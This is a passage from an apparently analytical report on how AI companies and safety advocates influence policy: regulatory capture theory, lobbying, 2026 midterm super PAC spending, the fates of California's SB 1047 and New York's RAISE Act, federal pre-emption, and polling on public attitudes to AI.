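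Zwetsloot says that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts and not need fellowships. Britain has come closest, with about £100 million of public money for the AI Safety Institute that grew out of its taskforce. Staff on public salaries would not depend on a donor, though a government could still choose people who share one view of the risk. Legislatures have also often preferred not to spend money on such salaries.

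Even complete records of donations would not show what the staff did at work. The British government declined to tell openDemocracy what an employee of Faculty, an AI company with large public contracts, had done in the technology department. A bill in Congress names its sponsors but not the staff who drafted it, so voters cannot tell whether a Horizon fellow wrote any of the GAIN AI Act.

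## How AI companies shape the rules that bind them

An AI company has less need than a charity to place people in government offices, because officials who want to know how its models behave usually have to ask the company. Critics of this dependence warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence turns policy against the public interest. Some of them think AI companies want strict rules that would keep rivals out, while others think the companies want weak rules or none.

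### Strict rules, weak rules and no rules

The first view goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. A government can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or help to fix prices. Stigler expected established firms to prefer protection from new competitors over money, because newcomers would soon arrive to share the money.

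His example was the American limit on oil imports, which cost the country at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have gained as much from $2.5 billion in cash, but existing refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery. He also noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline to start since 1938.

Consumers put up with this despite outnumbering refiners because, as Stigler argued following Olson, a small group of producers organises more easily than a large public (ProMarket, 2021). But he did not think the largest firms got everything they wanted, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. The smallest refineries, for example, received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, compared with 3.8% for the largest.

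Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* notes that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. An essay in ProMarket admires his work but says that he overclaimed. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder reading by the economist Sam Peltzman. A law can protect the public and favour large firms at the same time. American companies must prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which protects patients but is much harder for a small company to afford. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but the cost of complying drove many small banks out of business.

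Stigler's account doesn't fit an industry that would rather have no regulator. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss described "corrosive" capture, in which firms make regulation weaker than the public interest requires. For AI, this would include persuading a legislature to pass no AI law.

### Why a rule that suits companies may not be capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adopts a definition of capture that covers both kinds. The policy outcome must go against the public interest, and industry influence must have brought it about. A harmful law that no company wanted is not capture, and neither is a good law that companies lobbied for.

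They adapted this definition partly from Carpenter, who warned against inferring capture merely from the fact that a rule suits an industry. Suppose every frontier developer lobbies for one national standard for reporting software flaws, and Congress adopts it. The developers save money because they no longer have to follow different rules in each state, and hospitals get their warnings sooner. The companies had influence and benefited from the result, but nobody captured anything. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), Carpenter asked anyone who alleges capture to provide

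1. an account of the public interest that others could test and dispute;
2. evidence that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
3. evidence that the industry sought the change and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

The first requirement is especially hard to meet for AI. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, they heard 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Someone who cares most about innovation could therefore see a licensing law as regulatory capture, while someone who cares most about safety could see the law's defeat that way.

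### What the experts said

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They found interviewees through lists of AI policy experts, web searches and referrals. They sought a range of political outlooks but did not choose people at random. Most of the experts worked at universities, think tanks or advocacy groups, and two were current or former congressional staff. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

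| Channel | How companies use it | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | They shape which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | They meet officials at dinners, briefings and in private | 13 |
| Academic capture | Their money and computing power steer research | 10 |
| Information management | They withhold some facts and publicise others | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to their expertise or fame | 7 |
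| Media capture | They pay for articles and host events with news outlets | 7 |

A company can set the agenda by writing its own rules first. In 2023, Anthropic published a policy on the safeguards it would add as its models improved, and several companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. Some experts feared that such documents would become the starting point for legislation. A former congressional staffer said that companies also like to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Wei and colleagues add that voluntary rules can often do good, and that legislators need a source of technical knowledge.

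Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One of those three thought legal barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Another said AI companies had no reason to seek such barriers until their products succeeded commercially, an argument that is much weaker now than in early 2024. Only four experts named donations as an important channel of influence, but the experts spoke before the industry set up its super PACs.

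Most of them did not think the industry had already captured American policy, though many disliked how much influence it had. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that capture has happened or is inevitable.

RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center carried out the study with gifts from RAND's supporters. Open Philanthropy is one of the centre's donors, and RAND researchers had advised on Biden's AI order a few months before the interviews. The paper does not say which donors paid for this work. It covers only corporate influence, so it does not examine RAND's own. That limit is reasonable for one study, and the paper states it openly, but experts from universities and think tanks may notice a company's influence more readily than their own employers'.

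### What 100 news articles can show

Two years later, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerated claims about technology. The researchers looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that members of the team made while discussing capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. Eleven of the Reuters reports contained no instances.

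Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, so their count of 249 instances does not show how far the industry has captured its regulators. An instance does not require a bad law, or any law. If a company complains that a proposed rule would stifle innovation, the complaint can count whether or not it is true. Seventeen of the articles described companies disregarding existing laws, such as those on copyright or privacy. Breaking a law may harm the public more than lobbying against it, but Wei and colleagues would not call the violation capture unless it led to a worse policy.

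The choice of articles greatly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the team's own collection but only 3% of the Reuters reports. Companies lobby all the time, so the low figure probably reflects what Reuters considers news. Reporters are even less likely to learn about private meetings.

Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44 and had none in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label that one of them still thought had too little evidence. This removed some obvious mistakes, but another team using the same list of mechanisms could easily have reached a different total.

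Birhane and colleagues urge policymakers to treat corporate capture as an emergency, but a descriptive study can't support so strong a conclusion. Three of the researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. The lab's funders include the MacArthur Foundation and the AI Collaborative of the Omidyar Group, which eBay's founder set up, so money from a technology fortune also helps fund this research.

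Interviews can uncover what happens in private, but the results depend on whom the researchers ask. News articles miss whatever reporters do not see, but anyone can check them. Both studies mention Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who joined the AI company Mistral. Two of Wei's experts independently said he then lobbied to exempt Mistral from the European Union's AI Act. This is good evidence that a company tried to weaken a law. To show that it succeeded, a researcher would have to compare drafts from before and after the lobbying and rule out other reasons for any change.

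### Lobbyists and witnesses

Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023. Industry hired 85% of them. Senior members of the European Commission held 77% of their registered meetings on AI that year with industry.

Lobbying spending is harder to interpret. Eight of the largest technology companies spent a combined $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics (cited in Kerr, 2025, *The real winners from Trump’s ‘AI action plan’?*). Meta spent the most, at $13.8 million, and employed 86 lobbyists. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, spent 388% more than in the same period of 2024, and OpenAI spent 44% more.

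Issue One called the industry's spending a record. But at that pace the eight companies would have spent $72 million over the year, only slightly more than the nearly $69 million five technology companies spent in 2022. Like the earlier figure, the new one covers every subject the companies lobbied on and does not show what they asked for. Baumgartner's study of American lobbying found that resources explained very little about who won, so a large budget is weak evidence that the law will change.

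Companies also influence legislators by testifying. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach says the technology industry overwhelmingly dominated the hearings, and at one point counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants. But the paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses and classes only eight as purely from the technology industry. Five more had a former or partial connection to it, including Yoshua Bengio, who had called for a pause, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, so a witness's employment history is a poor guide to what they told the senators. Nobody on the list represented a trade union or a consumer group.

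Leach finds that senators and industry witnesses shared three ideas: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must lead it. Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second, Senator Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses without that qualification. Leach, citing a 2024 essay by Burrell and Metcalf, also objects that witnesses spoke as if everyone would share the benefits, when a small group might collect most of them.

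It is less clear that the industry gave senators these ideas. Leach quotes an Nvidia executive telling the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then quotes Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker used it at the first hearing, before the executive testified. The idea that AI is unstoppable also did not make every senator passive. Blumenthal doubted that a pause would ever happen, but he still proposed licensing developers.

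### Fear as a barrier to rivals

People who accuse AI companies of promoting fear often draw on George Stigler's theory that industries obtain regulation that benefits them. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that lawmakers have panicked over new technologies since the printing press, and that the resulting laws entrench established firms. He also argues that large companies can shape the rules meant to restrain them. Dickinson would rather rely on older laws against fraud and injury, which apply to everyone. This remedy suits ordinary harms better than catastrophes, because courts mostly award damages after harm occurs, and a company could not compensate millions of victims.

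The economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance that could produce such laws. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported the ban because it closed their legal competitors for the day. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists. In Yandle's story, the Baptists are sincere and may be right about alcohol, so the ban could be a good idea even though bootleggers profit from it.

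The charge is more plausible when a law covers every developer than when it covers only the largest training runs. Suppose the law requires $10 million of safety tests. That is half the budget of a start-up that spends $20 million a year, but only 1% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. A law that covered every developer could close the start-up while barely affecting OpenAI. If the law covers only billion-dollar runs, the start-up pays nothing, and any company that can fund such a run can easily afford the tests.

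Altman's testimony partly supports this charge. In 2023 he asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models, which is what Stigler would expect from a leading firm. But he also said that new laws should not stop smaller companies, open-source projects or small-scale research. That concession would help new firms start, though it would do OpenAI little harm if those firms never grew large enough to compete.

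Those who allege regulatory capture have interests too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies and investors that make the allegation when it serves them, and cite Andreessen Horowitz, which funds AI start-ups and wants lighter rules.

### Safety as a substitute for law

The opposite charge is that companies offer their own safety measures so that governments will not impose binding ones. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, base this charge on a 2003 article by Tim Wu about file-sharing networks, whose designers tried to put copying beyond the reach of copyright law. Wu distinguished avoiding an existing law from changing it, and Yew and Judge apply both ideas to AI.

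Yew and Judge give encryption as one example of avoidance. A messaging company that cannot read its users' messages has nothing to hand over when a government demands them, which saves it trouble and money. The encryption also protects users, and Yew and Judge do not claim that such tools fail to work. But they argue that people who see only the protection will overlook the legal advantage. Google, for instance, told European officials that its privacy techniques would make it hard to comply with draft rules on data or to give authorities direct access to datasets.

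Safety evaluations can influence the law. In 2023 OpenAI told the US government that methods for assessing AI risks were "nascent" and that public effort should go into improving them. In 2024, responding to a California safety bill, Amodei cited the same immaturity as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". If legislators accept this argument, companies keep writing the tests and making voluntary promises based on them, and legislators later consult those companies as authorities.

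The claim that tests were immature was largely true, so it is hard to use as evidence of bad faith, even if it was also convenient for the companies. Yew and Judge are not hostile to safety research, since both work at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which specialises in it. Their criticism is strongest where a company never says how good the tests would have to become before it would accept a law.

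Companies may also support binding rules that apply mostly to others. At the first Senate hearing, an IBM executive asked for rules on particular uses of AI rather than on the technology itself. Several of Wei's experts had noticed companies pressing for this. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a mathematical model in which one firm builds a general-purpose system and another adapts it for a specific use, such as a bank's customer service. In the model, a weak safety standard for the second firm alone can make the product less safe than no standard at all if the first firm does less safety work because it expects the second to make up the difference. Suitable standards for both firms improve the product's safety and performance. Nobody has shown how often real developers behave this way, but the result is a reason to look closely at rules that spare the company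 asking for them.

### Telling the motives apart

The two charges predict different behaviour, and a company that sincerely feared its own technology would behave differently again.

| What a legislature proposes | A company that wants to exclude rivals | A company that wants to avoid binding rules | A company mainly worried about harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly tests for every developer, large or small | Supports them | Opposes them | Supports them if they reduce danger |
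| An exemption for small developers | Opposes it | Accepts it, and seeks one for itself | Accepts it for low-risk models |
| A law to replace voluntary promises | Supports it | Opposes or weakens it | Supports it |
| A limit that costs the company more than its rivals | Opposes it | Opposes it | Supports it if it reduces danger |

A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law. These companies would then have nothing new to do, while their competitors would have to pay to catch up.

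Most of the evidence from 2023 to 2025 fits the charge that AI companies weaken rules better than the charge that they use strict rules to keep out rivals. Wei's experts mainly feared weak rules, and they described attempts to widen exemptions from the European law. Kerr reports that Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI praised the plan to loosen restrictions on AI that Trump announced in July 2025. Companies that relied on strict rules to keep out rivals should have been alarmed, though praising a president's plan is easy and may earn his goodwill.

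Amodei's proposals of November 2026 are harder to explain as an attempt to avoid regulation. His waiting period would apply first to whichever company built a much more capable model, so Anthropic, as a leading developer, could lose more from it than a company trying to catch up. But a regulator with the power to block training runs might later refuse permission to newcomers, and calling for legislation carries little risk while the president opposes it.

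Companies' private conduct would be better evidence of their position on regulation than their public statements. Wei and colleagues note that many who support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Researchers could compare a company's speeches with the amendments its lobbyists propose and with its written comments to US agencies. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines such comments as a source of evidence for regulators. Researchers should also check the company's trade associations. A congressional staffer told Wei that these generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, so a company can praise a bill while an association it helps fund works to defeat it.

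## Campaign money and the fights over particular laws

Lobbyists have to work with whichever legislators voters elect. In the 2026 US midterm elections, people who lead, fund or work for AI companies also spent heavily to influence who won.

### How a super PAC works

Federal law limits a person's gifts to a candidate to a few thousand dollars per election. It sets no limit on gifts to a super PAC, because American courts decided in 2010 that the government may not cap money for campaigning that is independent of the candidate. The money usually moves in four steps:

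1. Donors give to a lead committee, such as the super PAC Leading the Future.
2. The lead committee passes money to affiliates. Leading the Future uses Think Big for races involving Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.
3. An affiliate buys advertisements for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign.
4. The affiliate reports large purchases to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) within a day or two, and names its donors in longer reports during the year.

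The 24- and 48-hour reports on campaign spending contain little information. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on 14 February, lists $124,722 for a Nevada company that produced and placed digital advertising against Alex Bores, a candidate in New York. The form gives the payee, the purpose and the candidate, but has no space for the committee's reason for opposing him.

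Donors who want privacy can give to a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that may campaign on issues and does not have to name its donors. If the non-profit then gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's report lists only the non-profit.

### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future mainly wants a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. By 22 November 2026, its committees had raised $80.8 million. About 93% of that came from four people: the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. The network had announced commitments of $140 million, but NDTV Profit reports that Brockman backed out of a second $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected.

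Public First supports candidates who want stricter regulation. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded it to counter Leading the Future. Its non-profit arm, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million of that, on condition that it not be used to influence federal elections. The condition has limited effect, because a gift that pays for public education frees other donors' money for campaigning. Scripps News wrote in September that half of the $80 million came from Anthropic, but Axios had reported in June that the company had given nothing after the first $20 million. Unless Anthropic gave again over the summer, its share was a quarter.

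Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the network's lead super PAC, and several of his employees also gave large sums, as Transformer's *Public First* (2026) shows.

Most of the election money, however, cannot be traced to a public donor. The network spends through two committees, one Democratic (Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, 2026) and one Republican (Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*, 2026). By 30 September, Public First Action had supplied about $23.3 million (80%) of the $29.2 million the committees had raised, and voters cannot learn who gave it that money. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* finds this ironic because the group campaigns for transparency from AI companies, and notes that Leading the Future names the donors behind its election spending.

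Leading the Future faces a different complaint about secrecy. In May 2026, the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center told the FEC that American Mission and Think Big had routed payments through shell companies to conceal who was doing their work, an allegation that remains unproven (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026).

Published totals for the two networks differ because they count different things.

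| Network | Sum | What it counts | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | Total in NDTV Profit, without a breakdown | 7 November |
| Leading the Future | $37.3 million | Independent spending on federal races, from FEC filings | 22 November |
| Public First | Over $63 million | The group's own figure for the midterms | 7 November |
| Public First | $26.4 million | Independent spending by its two committees, from FEC filings | 1 December |

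The larger totals probably include state races, donations to other committees and operating costs. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, a Californian running for Congress.

Reports also differ on how much Leading the Future spent through its affiliates to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina who lost the election. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports over $2 million, but counts only one affiliate, American Mission. A newer affiliate, Building the Future, spent another $2.51 million, according to Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026). Shortly after the election, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) put the two affiliates' combined spending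 at $4.8 million. The most complete figure is Citation Needed's count from the filings, which had reached $5.2 million by 22 November.

Guardrails Alliance and Meta were also involved on a smaller scale. Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC launched in June to oppose industry groups. It spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, and $300,000 supporting the challenger who beat him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Meta has its own committees, partly to resist state regulation. By June it had put $45 million into one and $20 million into another, and both were still dormant, according to the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Two other Meta committees worked on state races in Texas and Illinois.

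### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a law on the safety of frontier models. In November 2025, Leading the Future pledged to keep him out of Congress. He was an underdog from the start in the Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and Governor Kathy Hochul both endorsed Nadler's protégé, Micah Lasher. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind Lasher.

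Think Big spent $8.16 million against Bores, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Some of its advertisements attacked him for having worked at the data company Palantir, although Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the network's backers. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15.03 million supporting Bores, and other committees that favour strict AI rules added several million more.

Lasher won on 23 June with about 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%, but Leading the Future did not celebrate. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode said Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous. Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology industry group, dismissed such claims as spin from the losing side. We can't know how the primary would have gone without the money, and Bloomberg's contribution makes the money's effect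 even harder to isolate. Including that contribution, spending on Lasher's side came to at least $18 million, not far below the total on Bores's side.

The industry gained little if its aim was a congressman who would leave AI companies alone. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wants a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he promised not to take his cues from either of the AI companies whose money was spent on the race. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

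Carson called the result a tactical defeat but a strategic victory, a claim that almost no result could have disproved. There is some evidence for it, though. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the network was unlikely to attack another candidate on that scale (*Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*).

### Why win rates do not measure influence

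By 7 November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed had won (85%), with two races still uncalled. Public First had 10 winners out of 17 (59%). These figures show that Leading the Future chose candidates who were more likely to win, but they don't measure how many results either network changed.

Suppose a network backs 40 candidates who would each have a 95% chance of winning without its money, and 8 who would each have a 40% chance. Even if its money has no effect, it can expect about 41 winners out of 48. Another network might back ten candidates with a 20% chance each and double their chances. It would expect only four winners, but two of them would have lost without its help.

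Leading the Future's choices were closer to the first case. In March, Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) credited it with three wins out of three. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* notes that the two winners in Texas avoided run-offs by taking more than half the vote, so their races were never close. American Mission had spent $747,550 on one and $511,025 on the other. An analysis by The Intercept, summarised in HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

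Elections also depend on many things besides AI. Graham lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024, on a night when Democrats won across the country. The $5.2 million did not prevent her defeat, but this does not show that support from the AI industry caused it.

Winners also don't always do what their donors want. Donalds supported state AI regulation after receiving the network's help. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

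The greatest influence of campaign money might not appear in election results. Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, which spent about $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, thinks that this and similar campaigns probably made many other candidates hesitate to propose rules for cryptocurrency. If a legislator drops a bill for fear of the same treatment, policy is affected in a way that would not show up in a super PAC's win rate. Meta's $65 million could have frightened legislators before any of it was spent.

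Piper argues that the method fails for AI because voters care about AI, whereas most ignored cryptocurrency. The Bores race and Brown's return to the Senate in November fit her argument, but neither shows how many bills legislators planned and never introduced. To find out, researchers would have to interview legislators and compare the bills they planned with those they filed.

### Advertisements that never mention AI

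The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the technology industry's power, has collected more than 175 advertisements by AI-linked groups. Most of the advertisements do not discuss AI, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Both networks ran such advertisements. One from Leading the Future's side praised Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for standing up to drug companies, and one from Public First's side repeated Trump's praise for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican (ArcaMax). In Illinois, AI and cryptocurrency groups promised Democratic voters a fight against Trump (Fortune, 2026).

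Voters still gave Hoyle and Maloy the right to sit in Congress. Candidates state their own positions, and groups with other causes use the same tactic. But a voter who has heard only about drug companies has had no chance to accept or reject a national AI framework, so neither network can claim the result as consent to its policy. An advertisement's disclaimer names the committee that paid for it, but viewers learn little from a name like American Mission or Jobs and Democracy.

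The buyers may also have avoided the subject because they doubted that their AI policy was popular, since they would have had good reason to mention a popular one. A kinder explanation is that they expected voters to care more about other things.

### What legislators passed and what became law

Money and advocacy matter to the public mainly through the laws that result. Three disputes had reached these outcomes by December 2026:

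| Dispute | What supporters first got through a legislature | What took its place |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | A duty of reasonable care against catastrophes, a means of shutting models down, outside audits | SB 53: publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act | A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million | Published safety plans and incident reports, with fines of up to $3 million |
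| State AI laws | A ten-year federal ban on enforcing them, passed by the House of Representatives only | No ban; an executive order against some state laws |

### California's SB 1047

Wiener, then a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its official sponsors, which helped draft and promote it, were Encode, Economic Security California Action (an economic justice group), and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

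In July, Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if Wiener made certain changes. In August, he removed a planned state agency for frontier models, along with criminal penalties for making false statements to it. He also narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Wiener said that many of the changes came from Anthropic. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. This is unusually good evidence of influence, because the request, the amendment and Wiener's acknowledgement are all public.

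OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz still opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

The veto is much harder to trace to lobbying. Opponents asked for it, but Newsom's stated reason only partly matched theirs. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He said this could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models proved just as dangerous. A company that only wanted less regulation would probably not have asked him to consider the risks of more models. He may have had other motives, but heavy lobbying before a veto does not prove that the lobbying caused it.

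Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Safety advocates had helped put the subject on California's agenda and keep it there, but the law contained much less than they had asked for. In November 2026, Wiener won his seat in Congress with Public First's help.

### New York's RAISE Act

Bores and a state senator, Andrew Gounardes, sponsored the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025. New York governors can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) describes how Hochul used this power to weaken the reporting rules and reduce the penalties, bringing the law closer to California's. She signed the bill in December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

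The companies got the milder law they had wanted. Leading the Future now says it supports the final law, and cites this as proof that it does not oppose every state rule. Yet it spent $8 million against the man who wrote the law, largely because he had pushed for a stronger version.

Nearly all of that money was spent after Hochul signed, so it cannot have caused her amendments. The threat of spending might have influenced her, since the network had announced its campaign against Bores a month earlier. But she could also have acted because companies lobbied her directly, because she wanted one standard for New York and California, or because Trump had just ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws. The record shows whose preferences the final text came closer to, but not which of these pressures led to the changes.

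Bores and his allies got a law enacted, which most AI safety advocates have not done. Their influence is easier to show than the industry's because the legislature passed their bill before the governor changed it.

### The attempts to stop states regulating AI

Federal pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Supporters of pre-emption say that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down. Opponents answer that Congress has so far offered almost nothing to replace the laws it would override. The dispute has gone through these stages:

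1. In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a large budget bill, which passed the House by one vote.
2. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the ban so that states regulating AI would risk losing federal money for broadband. He and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for laws such as those protecting children.
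3. Blackburn withdrew from the agreement and moved to delete the ban altogether. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.
4. Later that year, Republican leaders tried to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill, and failed.
5. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and other departments to consider withholding some grants. An executive order cannot repeal a state law.
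6. In early 2026, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. He made his defiance part of his campaign for the state senate, and won his race in June.

AI safety groups opposed the ban in 2025, as did 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and many groups concerned with children or musicians, so no single group can take credit for the 99 to 1 vote. Campaign money from the two networks could not have influenced the vote, because neither network existed yet. Leading the Future launched the following month, and its founders may well have concluded that lobbying alone was not enough.

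The executive order is easier to connect to its advocates. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had argued for overriding state laws, and the order gave him a role in drafting legislation for the president to recommend to Congress. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), Sacks also backs Innovation Council Action, a non-profit that planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose.

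The two networks agree more on pre-emption than their advertisements and attacks suggest. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Leading the Future, wants a national framework and denies opposing all state laws. Carson told CNBC that pre-emption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law. They disagree about how strict the federal law must be before states give up their own laws, which is the question that matters most to the public.

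Since the election, pre-emption without strong federal rules has become less likely. Democrats will control the House from January, and Ted Lieu, who co-chairs their commission on AI, says that members of both parties reject "preempting with nothing". In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes. Leading the Future's spokesman reminded the winners of this as a warning to those who want regulation, but it applies equally to his own side. Opponents of pre-emption have the advantage that Baumgartner found in defending existing policy, since they need only 41 senators to keep the laws of California and New York and Illinois's law on audits.

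## Whether advocates want what the public wants

After the November elections Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, said voters were firmly on the side of more safeguards and more regulation, NDTV Profit reports. Advocates of many kinds defend themselves this way. Whoever funds them, they say, they only voice what most people already think. Polls can test the defence, but a poll can measure four different things:

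1. which side of a question people are on;
2. how strongly they feel about it;
3. how AI ranks against their other concerns;
4. whether they still support a policy once they hear what it would cost.

A voter might think AI is dangerous but rarely worry about it, choose her candidate because of food prices, and turn against a ban once she learns that it would delay a medicine. An advocate who told a legislator only that she thinks AI is dangerous would mislead the legislator, even though the statement is true.

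### Which side people are on

NBC News polled 1,000 registered American voters between 27 February and 3 March 2026. According to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026), 57% said AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34% said the opposite, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. In NBC's exit poll of people who voted in November, two-thirds said AI would harm society more than help it. The questions and the groups polled were different, so the results don't show how far opinion moved between the two polls.

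British surveys find strong support for legal controls on AI. In a national survey for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of a seriously harmful AI product. National Technology News' *72% of UK public say new laws would ‘boost comfort’ with AI* reports that more than 75% wanted government or independent regulators, rather than companies alone, to oversee safety. Half of the public did not feel that current decisions about AI represented their views and values, according to the institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*.

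People who distrust companies do not necessarily trust politicians. In NBC's spring poll, 33% said neither American party was handling AI well. The forum essay *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), by a technology founder, cites a finding that 84% of Britons worry that their government cares more about the technology industry than about public safety.

The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that organised the superintelligence statement, commissioned a well-known poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It reported that 64% wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. This supports PauseAI US's claim that many Americans would rather wait. But the 64% includes people who would accept superintelligence if it were proven safe, so it does not show majority support for a permanent ban.

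American opinion is also a poor guide to the world's. In a 2024 Ipsos poll of 32 countries, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The real gap may be smaller, because Ipsos polled online and its Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the population. The question also covered everyday products, not superintelligence. Still, an advocate who cites American worries on behalf of humanity needs to show that people elsewhere share them.

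### How strongly they feel

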